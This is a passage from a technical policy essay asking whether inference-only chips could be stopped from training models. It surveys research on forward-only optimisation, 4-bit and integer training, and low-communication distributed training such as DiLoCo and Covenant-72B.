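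Every method in this comparison evaluated the same number of training samples. An evolution strategy only has to generate the answers, so if the methods' answers were of similar length, it outperformed the others with about a quarter of the arithmetic.

*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) reports good results on harder tasks than Countdown, which is a single narrow test, using a method called EGGROLL. Running thousands of different copies of a model is normally slow because each has its own weights. EGGROLL makes each random change the product of two thin matrices, like an adapter, so all copies can share the main multiplication. This reaches up to 91 percent of the speed of plain inference. The restriction adds hardly any noise. By the formula in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026), the thinnest possible matrices raise the variance by about 0.1 percent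 for a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix.

With 32 GPUs and 12 hours, EGGROLL raised the score of a 14-billion-weight RWKV-7 model from 13 to 30 percent on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, and from 7 to 33 percent on the 2025 problems. Sarkar and colleagues could not run GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, on this model because Adam needed too much memory. On a 7-billion-weight version, EGGROLL outperformed GRPO. RWKV models keep no growing KV cache, which leaves more memory for copies. EGGROLL still performed about as well as GRPO on Qwen's transformers, which do keep one.

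A model that improves at one task through evolution strategies may lose other abilities. Qiu and colleagues found that a model trained to give short answers stayed closer to its original behaviour with evolution strategies than with GRPO. But *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) tested more datasets and longer training, and found substantial forgetting. The proposed explanation, summarised in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026), is that evolution strategies make larger changes and spread them over more of the weights. The forgetting might not matter to an owner who wants a specialist model.

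### Why fine-tuning tolerates the noise

In theory, none of this should work on models with billions of weights. A loss reading combines the effects of all the nudged weights. If gᵢ is the true gradient of one weight and zᵢ its random sign, the estimate for that weight is

gᵢ + Σ zᵢzⱼgⱼ, summed over every other weight j

The sum averages to zero over many nudges, but in any single nudge it is random noise from all the other weights. For d weights and n nudges, the squared error of the whole estimate is (d − 1)/n times the squared length of the gradient. The tiny layer has four weights, so the squared error after one nudge is three times the squared length of the gradient. With 13 billion weights, it is about 13 billion times the squared length. Under classical theory, the optimizer would have to take steps smaller by about that factor, but MeZO needed 32 times as many steps as Adam.

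Malladi and colleagues explain the gap by the shape of the loss. A pretrained model already does most of what the new task requires, and the loss has noticeable curvature in only a few directions. Random changes in the flat directions do little harm, so the slowdown depends on the number of curved directions rather than the number of weights. They cite earlier work in which fine-tuning succeeded even when limited to changing the weights in fewer than 200 directions. MeZO also failed without a prompt that made the new task resemble ordinary text prediction, which fits this explanation.

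Ma, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating LLM Pretraining with Zeroth-Order Curvature on Idle Serving Compute*, place more emphasis on the number of weights being trained, d. They measured how closely an estimate matches the direction of the true gradient, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The expected value is √(2/(πd)), or about 0.00004 for a model with 350 million weights and 0.0009 for an adapter with 790,000. But Malladi and colleagues found that training an adapter was not much faster than training all the weights, so the shape of the loss is probably the more important reason.

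### Pretraining without a backward pass

Forward-only methods do far worse when a model starts from random weights. Ma and colleagues pretrained a 355-million-weight model with a method like MeZO. Its loss got stuck near 8.5, while the same model's loss fell below 3.0 in the same number of steps with AdamW, a common version of Adam. A loss of 8.5 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 4,900 equally likely tokens, compared with 20 at a loss of 3.0. With the MeZO-like method, the model made almost no progress after the first few thousand steps, so training longer would not have helped.

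Testing more nudges per update helps. Sarkar and colleagues pretrained a small recurrent network, six layers deep and 256 numbers wide, entirely in 8-bit integers, with up to 1,048,576 nudged copies of the network per update. It reached 3.40 bits per byte of text (lower is better), while a transformer of the same depth and width trained with the backward pass reached 3.58. The forward-only run took about 180 times as many GPU-hours. The transformer was trained with the simplest optimizer instead of Adam, so the comparison probably understates what the backward pass can do.

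The computation required is likely to rise steeply with model size. Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré (2026), in *Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining through Model Sharding*, note that the number of nudges needed to keep the noise constant grows in proportion to the number of weights. The computation for each forward pass does too, so the total per step grows with the square of the number of weights. They split the model into experts that learn separately from different parts of the data, so that a nudge to one adds no noise to the others. After about 150 GPU-hours, two experts reached a loss of 1.76 per byte, while undivided models reached between 2.00 and 2.11. But all these models had only about 8.4 million weights, and experts trained separately cannot learn from one another. Others have tried to pretrain a 20-million-weight model and GPT-2 Small, which are also tiny by current standards.

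### The grade for each kind of training

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are possible without a backward pass, though usually more expensive. The chip's owner needs only some numbers to adjust and a way to score the result. If the chip's weights are fixed, the owner can instead train adapters or entries in the KV cache. Malladi and colleagues tested MeZO with both and got results similar to those from training all the weights.

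If each of MeZO's 40,000 forward passes covered 16 texts of 400 tokens, the run would process 256 million tokens, which would take about four hours at the speed of Taalas's HC1. Training this way needs neither transposed weights nor access to individual layers. A chip designer could prevent it only by ensuring that the owner can't change any number that influences the model's answers.

For pretraining, the penalty is almost as limiting as being unable to train at all. At 400 trillion operations per second each, 16,384 GPUs could do the arithmetic for Llama 3 70B in about 11 days. Even if the factor of 180 from the small network did not grow, the run would take five and a half years, and the theory suggests that the factor would grow by thousands. However, a better algorithm could reduce this penalty without any change to the chip, so this barrier is less certain than physically fixed weights.

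Forward-only chips can speed up pretraining if they work alongside a chip that has a backward pass. In Ma and colleagues' method, the training chip computes the gradient and the inference chips estimate how sharply the loss curves for each weight. These estimates only set the size of each weight's step, so they can be much less accurate than a gradient. With this help, a 770-million-weight model took 3.9 hours to reach a loss that took 7.5 hours with AdamW. Ma and colleagues emulated the inference chips on their training hardware and assumed that moving data between the two would not be the main bottleneck. But at every step, the training chip has to send out all the weights and receive a set of estimates as large as the gradient, so slow links would hinder this arrangement as well.

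## Experiments in training at low precision

Trained models run well in low-precision number formats, so an inference chip could omit high-precision ones. That omission would keep the chip from training only if training needed high precision, which seemed plausible in 2019. *Survey and Benchmarking of Machine Learning Accelerators* (2019) observed that training generally used higher precision, particularly floating point, while lower precision, including integers, worked reasonably well for inference. Developers have since trained large language models with most of the arithmetic in 8 bits, and later in 4.

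During training, a chip can multiply numbers in one format, add up the products in another (accumulation), and store the weights between steps in a third. "4-bit training" usually refers only to the format used for multiplication.

### From 32 bits to 4

A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that sets its size, and a fraction that holds its digits. Integers have no exponent, so they are evenly spaced.

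| Format | Exponent and fraction bits | Largest number | Smallest number above 0 | Next number above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 and 23 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 10⁻⁴⁵ | 1.0000001 |
| BF16 | 8 and 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 10⁻⁴⁰ | 1.0078 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 and 3 | 448 | 0.002 | 1.125 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 5 and 2 | 57,344 | 0.000015 | 1.25 |
| FP4 | 2 and 1 | 6 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| INT8 | none | 127 | 1 | 2 |

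FP4 can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives. To make it usable, chips store a shared scale factor with each small block of numbers. In Nvidia's version, NVFP4, 16 numbers share an 8-bit scale. If the largest number in a block is 0.03, the chip divides the whole block by 0.005, which turns 0.03 into 6. A value of 0.012 becomes 2.4 and rounds to 2, which stands for 0.010. A value of 0.001 becomes 0.2 and rounds to zero.

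*The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point* (Lemieux and Overton, 2026) traces how training moved to lower precision. AlexNet, the image classifier that started the deep-learning boom in 2012, used 32-bit numbers because its GPU was eight times faster with them than with 64-bit ones. Nvidia reintroduced 16-bit floating point in 2016 and later added 8-bit and, in 2025, 4-bit formats. The circuitry for multiplying two numbers grows with the square of the number of digits. BF16 has eight significant binary digits and FP4 has two, so the core of an FP4 multiplier needs only about a sixteenth of the logic. Multiplication now needs less circuitry than addition, which gives designers a reason to reduce the circuitry in accumulators.

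### Adding up with 14 bits

The Chinese company DeepSeek used FP8 to train DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights, on 14.8 trillion tokens. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), most layers used FP8 for all three multiplications, which compute the forward pass, the error signal and the weight gradient. In trials on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, the loss stayed within 0.25 percent of the loss from training in BF16.

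DeepSeek used Nvidia H800 GPUs, whose FP8 units keep only about 14 bits when they add up products. The unit shifts 32 products to align with the largest, then cuts off every bit beyond the fourteenth. If the total has reached 1,000, the values it can hold are 1/16 apart, so a product of 0.05 is lost. With 32-bit accumulation, the spacing would be about 0.00006.

The error grows with the number of products in each sum. DeepSeek multiplied two random matrices with 4,096 products per sum and found a maximum relative error of nearly 2 percent. Inference also has sums of this length, because the length depends on the width of the model. But the sums in a weight gradient run over all the tokens in a batch, and there can be far more than 4,096 of those.

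DeepSeek's solution was to split the sum into short sums of 128 products each, so a sum of 4,096 products becomes 32 short ones. After each short sum, the program copies the result to the GPU's general-purpose units, which apply the scale factors and add it to a 32-bit total. These units are much slower, but they do only one addition for every 128 products. One group of threads can also keep multiplying while another moves its totals, so the fix adds little time. It should also reduce the effect of a limit on the speed of high-precision accumulation, such as the one in Nvidia's GeForce gaming cards.

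DeepSeek called this a compromise and asked chip makers for higher-precision accumulators, a request it repeated in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*. *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) argues that the need for such custom programs confirms that earlier FP8 methods were not economically viable, and recommends that developers rigorously test whether new methods match BF16. That was a fair objection to FP8 as a convenient way to save money, but it matters less for an owner who has no higher-precision multipliers and is willing to write the programs.

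### Ten trillion tokens in 4 bits

In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), Nvidia trained a 12-billion-weight model on 10 trillion tokens using 4-bit multiplication and compared it with the same model trained in FP8. The 4-bit model's loss was less than 1 percent higher for most of the run and slightly more than 1.5 percent higher towards the end, when the optimizer takes smaller steps. The two models did about equally well on most tests of ability.

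| Average score, percent | FP8 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and reasoning | 68.99 | 69.82 |
| Mathematics | 86.20 | 86.88 |
| Multilingual | 77.93 | 80.24 |
| Programming | 59.52 | 56.67 |
| Common sense | 77.29 | 76.75 |

Nvidia suspects that noise in the tests explains the lower programming score. On MMLU-Pro, a demanding test of knowledge, the models scored 62.62 and 62.58 percent.

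The run depended on four techniques, and removing any of them partway through made the loss worse. The simplest was to keep the first two and last eight of the model's 62 blocks in BF16. These ten blocks contain 16 percent of the large multiplications. Training broke down when every layer used FP4, and the last layers were the cause.

Another technique, the random Hadamard transform, reduces outliers, which force a large scale factor on their block and make the smaller numbers round to zero. The transform mixes the numbers in a group by adding and subtracting them in fixed patterns, with some signs flipped at random. A group of 8, 0, 0 and 0 can become 4, 4, 4 and 4. If both factors of a multiplication go through the same transform, its effects cancel out in the product. Nvidia needed this only for the weight gradients.

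The forward pass groups the weights into blocks along the rows of W, while the backward pass uses the transpose of W and groups them along the columns. The same weight can then have two different scale factors and round to two different values, so the backward pass computes the gradient of a slightly different network. To prevent this, Nvidia gave each 16 × 16 square of weights a single scale factor that both passes use.

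Finally, Nvidia used stochastic rounding for the gradients, because rounding to nearest biases them. It kept rounding to nearest for weights and activations, because stochastic rounding made the forward pass less accurate.

Much of the training used more than 4 bits. The chips accumulated products in 32 bits and kept attention, normalisation and the model's input and output layers in BF16 or FP32. The main copy of the weights, the gradients and both of Adam's averages were in FP32, so they took up at least as much memory as in ordinary mixed-precision training.

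The choice of 4-bit format also affects how much training a model needs. MXFP4, the format in OpenAI's Jalapeño, shares each scale among 32 numbers and allows only powers of two as scales. In a separate test on a model with 8 billion weights, Nvidia needed 36 percent more tokens with MXFP4 to reach the same loss as with NVFP4.

### Longer runs, and how they failed

Nvidia then used NVFP4 for a model with 550 billion weights, of which 55 billion are active for each token. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports pretraining on 20 trillion tokens. To estimate the harm from 4-bit arithmetic, Nvidia switched copies of the model to BF16 at three points in the run and trained them on another 74 billion tokens. On average, the 4-bit model's loss was less than 0.4 percent higher than that of the BF16 copies. The gap was smaller than in the 12-billion-weight model, but a short stretch of BF16 may not recover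 everything a full BF16 run would have gained.

After about 8 trillion tokens, the loss suddenly began to rise. Nvidia had switched from FP32 to BF16 for adding up the gradients of the output layer, to speed up communication, and it traced the rise to this change. The model was also learning to predict tokens further ahead, and each of these extra predictions counted only a twentieth as much as the main one. Their contributions to the gradient were so small that they disappeared when added in BF16. Nvidia went back to an earlier copy of the model and restored FP32 for the gradients, and training recovered with the multiplications still in 4 bits.

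A second breakdown came at around 16 trillion tokens, and Nvidia never found its cause. Switching everything to BF16 didn't help, so 4-bit arithmetic probably wasn't the cause, or at least Nvidia removed it too late. Nvidia avoided the breakdown by reducing the learning rate earlier and ending the run at 20 trillion tokens.

It is less clear whether some layers must stay in higher precision. Castro, Panferov and colleagues (2025), in *Quartet*, ran all the large layer multiplications in FP4 and found the results competitive with 8-bit and 16-bit training. But Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, found that an 8-billion-weight model with every layer in 4 bits broke down after more than 300 billion tokens, even with their best combination of techniques. With the last 15 percent of layers in BF16, the same model trained on a trillion tokens, and its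 final loss was less than 1.2 percent higher than with BF16 training. For a 30-billion-weight mixture-of-experts model, the gap was below 0.81 percent. They also found that methods that ended up worse often looked better at first, and the ranking of methods did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens.

*Dory1.0-4B* (2026) is a counterexample that used NVFP4 for about 4.5 trillion tokens without exempting the first or last of the model's main layers, then continued in BF16. The model's unusual design normalises its numbers, which may be why it didn't need the exemption. It still used FP32 for the main weights, Adam's averages and adding up gradients. NVFP4 was only about 20 percent faster than BF16.

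### Coarse storage for the weights

Storing the weights themselves in a coarse format is harder. In the earlier rounding example, updates of 0.001 left a BF16 weight of 1.0 unchanged. In FP8 the next number above 1.0 is 1.125, so with ordinary rounding an increase has to exceed 0.0625 to have any effect.

In *ECO*, Nikdan, Zandieh and colleagues (2026) found a way to train with weights stored in FP8 without keeping a higher-precision copy. After each update, their optimizer rounds the weight and puts the amount lost to rounding into the running average of the gradient, which it already keeps. With a typical setting of 0.9 for that average, the next update includes 10 percent of the lost amount, the one after that 9 percent, and so on, with the total approaching the full amount. Rounding may remove part of it again, but that part goes back into the average.

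The method nearly matched training with a fine copy on models of up to 2.1 billion weights and in fine-tuning a 16-billion-weight model in 4-bit integers. It cut the memory for weights and optimizer state by up to a quarter, but it still needs an average with enough digits to hold the lost amounts. Nikdan and colleagues also note that earlier work found FP8 too coarse for accumulating weight updates in large language models.

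Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Full-Stack FP4*, instead reduced the precision of the optimizer. They stored its average of squared gradients in about 5 bits per number and kept the main weights in BF16, with no FP32 copy. Part of each layer and the most sensitive steps of attention also stayed in BF16. A 3-billion-weight model reached a loss of 2.286, 0.84 percent higher than the 2.267 reached in BF16. The run covered 64 billion tokens, far fewer than the 300 billion after which Agrusa and colleagues saw a model fail, so it is weak evidence about a full pretraining run.

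### Integers only

Some inference chips have no floating point. TPU v1, for example, multiplied 8-bit integers and added up the products in 32 bits. Shalby, Pittorino and Roveri (2026), in *Memory-Efficient Integer-Only Training of Deep Neural Networks*, trained image classifiers using only 8-bit and 32-bit integers. Each array of weights, activations or gradients consists of 8-bit integers that share a power-of-two scale, whose exponent the program tracks separately. To multiply two arrays, the program multiplies the integers and adds the exponents. It then shifts the 32-bit results back into 8 bits with stochastic rounding, and looks up functions such as the exponential in small tables.

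| Model and dataset | FP32, percent correct | Integers only, percent correct |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.7 | 76.4 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 70.6 | 69.4 |
| Small vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 90.9 | 88.0 |
| Larger vision transformer, fine-tuned, CIFAR-10 | 99.1 | 96.1 |

The older ResNets lost little, but the transformers lost about three points, which more than quadrupled the larger one's errors. ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, fell from 94.7 percent with 8-bit integers to 91.8 percent with 6-bit and 70.5 percent with 4-bit, even though the optimizer's average stayed at 8 bits. Stochastic rounding was important here too, since rounding to nearest reduced the 8-bit score to 89.3 percent.

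Shalby and colleagues have not yet applied the method to language models or to Adam, which would need integer square roots and divisions. The lack of an integer version of Adam may not matter much to a chip owner, because a host processor can run Adam in ordinary floating point. But nobody has tested at scale whether a large language model would tolerate 8-bit integers in the backward pass over trillions of tokens.

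### Supplying the missing digits

Training still needs high-precision numbers for gradient sums and weight updates. As described earlier, a host processor can do the updates if the gradients reach it quickly enough. In a run like Nvidia's, the transfer would take far less time than the computation. The 12-billion-weight model processed about 6 million tokens per step, which would take a single chip 18 minutes at 400 trillion operations per second. Sending 48 GB of 32-bit gradients to the host at 64 GB per second would take less than a second, and returning the new weights in 4-bit form would take even less time.

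If the chip can't add up gradients accurately between batches, the host can also do the adding. The chip would then send its gradients to the host after, say, every eight texts of 8,192 tokens. Calculating them would take about 12 seconds and sending them 0.75 seconds, so training would take about 6 percent longer.

Low-precision multipliers can also be used to compute higher-precision products. To multiply 47 by 36, someone who can only multiply single digits works out 4 × 3, 4 × 6, 7 × 3 and 7 × 6, shifts the results into place and adds them. Chips can do the same in binary. Lemieux and Overton cite work in which low-precision units emulated 64-bit matrix multiplication more than 80 times faster than the chip's own 64-bit units. An FP4 multiplier handles two binary digits of each number at a time, so multiplying two eight-digit binary numbers takes 4 × 4 = 16 steps. If an owner did this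 for the 15 percent of layers that Nvidia recommends keeping in higher precision, the layers would need about 0.85 + 0.15 × 16 = 3.25 times as many multiplications as with FP4 throughout, and attention would add more. The chip could still do the higher-precision work, but it would need substantially more computation.

Scher and Thiergart doubted that precision could reliably separate training from inference. They gave the example of Inflection AI, which had used FP8 to train a large model in 2023. The 4-bit training runs since then make their judgement more convincing.

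A designer might still try leaving out high-precision accumulation, since inference tolerates 14-bit sums better than training does. But the owner could keep the sums short, as DeepSeek did, and combine them in any unit that adds at higher precision. Even without such a unit, a program could represent each total as two low-precision numbers, one for the main value and one for the remainder, much as Kahan summation does. To prevent that, the designer would have to stop the owner from programming the chip's general arithmetic units. That restriction would then be the obstacle to training, whatever number formats the chip had.

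## Experiments in training over slow connections

Since 2023, researchers have found ways to train with far less traffic. Some want to spread training over several data centres, and others want volunteers to train models together over the internet. Their methods could make slow links between pods less effective as a barrier to training. The barrier looks promising because, for Llama 3.1 405B, exchanging gradients after every step requires about 1.5 million times as much traffic between pods as inference does.

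### Four ways to divide the work

Developers have four main ways to divide a model's work among chips, and they usually combine several. Data parallelism copies the model, while tensor, pipeline and expert parallelism divide it.

Tensor parallelism splits each table of weights across several chips. The tiny layer from the first section has a W with rows (2, 1) and (0, 3) and receives the input (1, 2). One chip could hold the column (2, 0) and multiply it by 1, while another holds the column (1, 3) and multiplies it by 2. Their partial results, (2, 0) and (2, 6), have to be added to get the layer's output, (4, 6). In a large model, the chips have to add up partial results about twice per layer for every token. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and is 16,384 numbers wide, so at two bytes per number the partial results come to about 8.3 MB per token.

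Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different chips. Expert parallelism splits up the experts, which are the parallel blocks of a mixture-of-experts model, and sends each token to the chips that hold the experts it needs.

| Form | Each chip or group holds | Traffic in training | Traffic in inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The whole model | A gradient for every weight, once per step | None between copies |
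| Tensor | A slice of every layer | Partial results for every token, forward and backward | The same, forward only |
| Pipeline | Some of the layers | Activations forward, error signals back | Activations only |
| Expert | Some of the experts | Activations to the experts and back, then error signals | Activations only |

### Serving needs fast links too

According to the DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report, DeepSeek serves its 671-billion-weight model on units of at least 32 GPUs for reading prompts and at least 320 for generating answers. In the 320-GPU unit, groups of four GPUs use tensor parallelism for attention, and each GPU holds one expert per layer. 256 of the GPUs hold different experts, and each of the other 64 holds either an extra copy of a busy expert or a copy of the expert that every token uses.

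DeepSeek's model sends each token to eight specialised experts in each of 58 layers. Each expert receives 7,168 numbers at 8 bits each and returns the same number at 16 bits each. This comes to about 10 MB per token, nearly five million times the size of the token. Slowing the links that carry this data to hinder training would harm inference at least as much.

The links between pods are therefore the only fast links that training needs and inference can do without, and the designer has to choose the pod boundaries carefully. DeepSeek's GPUs that process prompts must send about 70 KB of KV cache per token to the GPUs that generate the answer, so both groups should be in the same pod. Together they have 352 GPUs, many more than the 128 in Scher and Thiergart's example. A pod of 128 could still serve the model, whose weights take up only 671 GB in 8 bits, but probably less efficiently.

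### Hundreds of steps, then one exchange

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how long it would take to train DeepSeek-V3 with ordinary data parallelism over home internet connections. At 60 megabits per second, each exchange of gradients would take about eight days, and the whole run would take 5,000 years.

DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, avoids most of these exchanges. Suppose two pods start with identical models in which one of the weights is 1.00. Each pod trains for 500 steps on its own data with AdamW, without contacting the other. By then the weight has fallen to 0.90 in one pod and 0.94 in the other. Each pod subtracts its new value from the old one, which gives differences of 0.10 and 0.06. The pods exchange these differences and calculate the average, 0.08. They do the same for every other weight. In symbols,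 with M pods, the average is

Δ = (1/M) · Σ (θ_start − θ_m)

where θ_start is the shared starting value and θ_m is the value that pod m has reached.

DiLoCo treats 0.08 as a gradient and gives it to a second optimizer with momentum, which moves a weight further if it has kept moving in the same direction over several rounds. Both pods then continue from the same new value, whereas if they averaged their weights, both would continue from 0.92. Each pod keeps its own Adam averages, which never have to cross the link.

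*DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, tested the method on a model with 150 million weights and eight groups of chips. With one exchange every 500 steps, the model reached a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary data parallelism using the same amount of computation. Perplexity expresses a model's uncertainty about the next token as a number of equally likely options, so lower is better. Perplexity was only 2.9 percent higher with exchanges every 1,000 steps than with exchanges every 50. *OpenDiLoCo* (2024) repeated the experiment with open-source software and reached 13.73, compared with 13.68 for ordinary training. It also trained a model on machines in three countries at once.

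### Loss and the number of pods

These models were tiny. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) trained models of seven sizes with an exchange every 30 steps, and carefully tuned both methods at each size. The table shows some of the results, including the change in loss relative to ordinary training.

| Weights | Ordinary loss | DiLoCo, 1 copy | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
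|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 335 million | 2.784 | −0.3% | +0.1% | +0.9% | +2.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 2.460 | −0.4% | +0.2% | +0.5% | +1.3% |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

DiLoCo's disadvantage against ordinary training shrinks as models grow. Charles and colleagues used this trend to choose settings for models with 4 billion and 10 billion weights, and DiLoCo beat ordinary training on both with less than a hundredth of the traffic.

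Part of this success comes from DiLoCo's second optimizer, which makes it do better than ordinary training even with a single copy of the model, when there are no other copies to exchange with. The gap between one copy and eight is therefore a fairer measure of the harm from infrequent exchange. At 2.4 billion weights, that gap is about 1.5 percent.

Even a small drop in loss takes a lot of computation. Epoch AI estimates that going from one copy to eight is like losing a third of the training compute, so the owner would need 1.5 times as much to compensate. Extending the trend to 10,000 copies gives a factor of six. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on the equivalent of 128 pods of 128 GPUs, and with one copy per pod, the same trend implies about 2.6 times the compute. This is far more than the 20 percent surcharge that Scher and Thiergart thought a determined state could afford. The extrapolation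 is shaky, though, because it ignores that the penalty shrinks as models get larger, and an owner could use fewer copies by having several pods share one.

### Spreading out the traffic

The original DiLoCo reduces total traffic but not the speed the link needs during an exchange, because all the weights still cross at once while the chips wait. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) made three changes. The pods exchange a few layers at a time on a rotating schedule, they keep training while the data is on its way, and they send each difference in 4 bits. A receiving pod still adds up the differences in 32 bits.

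Streaming DiLoCo was used to train a model with one billion weights on 250 billion tokens, with two groups of chips exchanging each layer every 100 steps. The model's loss was 2.45, the same as with ordinary training. The groups exchanged 11 terabytes, about 400 times less than the 4,418 terabytes exchanged in ordinary training. With unlimited bandwidth, both runs would have taken an estimated 6.75 hours. At one gigabit per second, the estimate rises to 8.75 hours for Streaming DiLoCo and 1,097 hours for ordinary training.

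The method also stores the last shared version of the weights and the second optimizer's momentum, which adds two thirds to the memory that the weights and Adam's averages take up. But the pods use only a few layers of this extra data at a time, so the rest can stay in the host computers. For a model with 100 billion weights, the chips need about 2 percent more memory.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), also from Google, lets pods run at different speeds. Each pod sends pieces of its model to a central program on ordinary processors, which combines whatever has arrived without waiting for slow or broken pods. A 5-billion-weight model trained this way in eight groups on a trillion tokens averaged 69.8 percent on text tests, against 70.1 for ordinary training, and 58.8 on image tests, against 58.7. With 9 billion weights, the largest size in the comparison, the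 method scored 0.2 points higher than ordinary training on text and 0.9 lower on images. In a simulation of the 5-billion-weight model in eight data centres, keeping the chips busy 95 percent of the time required a bandwidth of 0.84 gigabits per second instead of 198.

Google also tried this over real distances. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes training a 12-billion-weight model across four regions of the United States with 2 to 5 gigabits per second, more than 20 times faster than with ordinary synchronization. The technical paper calls the speed comparison "somewhat contrived", because a company planning to use the ordinary method would have reserved more bandwidth. More usefully, the exchanges fitted entirely within the time the chips spent computing. Google also combined different generations of TPU in one run, so an owner would not need matching chips.

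Not every version works this well. According to *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, the version in *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) did worse than ordinary training as early as pretraining. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) relaxes the method further by letting the copies differ slightly even after an exchange. This keeps the chips busier and makes training less vulnerable to failed connections, with results comparable to DiLoCo's.

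### Sending fewer and smaller numbers

Pods can also compress what they exchange. Quantization does this by using fewer bits per number, and 4 bits appears to be close to its limit. In Google's 2026 tests on a 2-billion-weight model, cutting the exchanged differences from 16 bits per number to 4 raised the loss by 0.09 percent. Cutting them to 2 bits raised it by 32 percent, and cutting them to 1 bit raised it by 83 percent.

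Sparsification sends only some of the numbers, usually the largest. It worked worse than sending 4-bit numbers in the Streaming DiLoCo experiments, but error feedback makes it much more useful. With error feedback, each pod keeps the changes it has not sent and adds them to the next round's, so small changes to a weight in the same direction eventually add up to one large enough to send. Slides from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, describe a third kind of compression, also used with error feedback, which replaces the table of gradients with two thin tables, much like an adapter. According to the slides, this reduces the amount of data sent by a factor of 10 to 100.

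*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) combines sparsification, error feedback and 2-bit numbers. Each group of GPUs sends the 64 largest differences from each block of 4,096. Each difference sent takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position in the block, so a block takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits. Sending every difference at 32 bits would take 131,072 bits per block, 146 times as many. The groups also exchange differences only once every 30 steps, so they send about 4,400 times less data than if they exchanged 32-bit gradients at every step.

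### Runs across distant sites

Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights, is the strongest demonstration so far. Anyone with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs could join the run, and up to 20 such groups contributed to each round. The groups computed for 20 minutes and then spent 70 seconds exchanging results, so the GPUs were busy about 94.5 percent of the time.

Lidin and colleagues give the link speeds as 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads, but this doesn't fit their other figures. By the arithmetic above, each group sends about 2 GB per round and downloads 2 GB from each of the 19 others. The download alone would take ten minutes at 500 megabits per second, but about 75 seconds at 500 megabytes per second. The links were therefore probably eight times as fast as stated, or about 4 gigabits per second, which is in the same range as Google's test.

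The table compares three models trained over the internet with two trained in single clusters. Each operation count is six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. Guessing would score 25 percent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Model | Connection | Weights | Tokens | Operations | MMLU, percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 10 billion | 1.0 trillion | 0.6 × 10²³ | 32.7 |
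| Consilience | Internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1 |
| K2 | One cluster | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10²³ | 65.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | One cluster | 70 billion | 2.0 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6 |

Covenant-72B scored lower than both single-cluster models on some other tests, such as HellaSwag, where it got 80.6 percent against 82.9 for K2 and 84.3 for Llama 2. The models were trained on different data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the slow links, but it rules out severe damage at this scale.

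A few runs have involved more weights or more machines. TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* reports that the company Macrocosmos trained a 100-billion-weight model on 48 single A100 GPUs in five American data centres, at about 65 percent of the speed of a single cluster. However, 48 A100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed would need about two and a half years to do as much computation as was used to train Covenant-72B. Pluralis, another start-up, trained a 7.5-billion-weight model on more than 1,700 consumer GPUs around the world. A method called DiLoCoX was used on a 107-billion-weight model, but according to the company 0G the test ran for only 4,000 steps over a simulated one-gigabit link, and the loss was 7.7 percent higher than with ordinary synchronization.

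All of these experiments are small by frontier standards. Covenant-72B took about a thirteenth of the computation used for Llama 3 70B. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet took about a thousandth of the compute used to train xAI's Grok 4. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (July 2026) likewise puts the largest successful decentralized run at about 0.1 percent of frontier scale.

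The small size of these runs is weak evidence about what a state could do, because a government with a large stock of inference chips would already have the compute that these projects lack. Epoch AI thinks training over the internet is probably feasible at frontier scale, but expects the projects to fall short because they cannot gather enough chips. The projects' compute has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models, and would take five and a half years to catch up if both trends continued.

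Big companies also train across sites, but with much better connections. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that developers have already trained frontier models, including Google's Gemini, across several data centres. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but says developers will probably build larger single sites first.

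### The traffic that remains

A 400-fold reduction like Streaming DiLoCo's would cut each pod's traffic in training Llama 3.1 405B from 131 GB per second to about 330 MB per second, which is still roughly 3,900 times what inference needs. A 3-gigabit-per-second connection could carry this traffic, so an owner whose pods have ordinary links between data centres could train with little delay.

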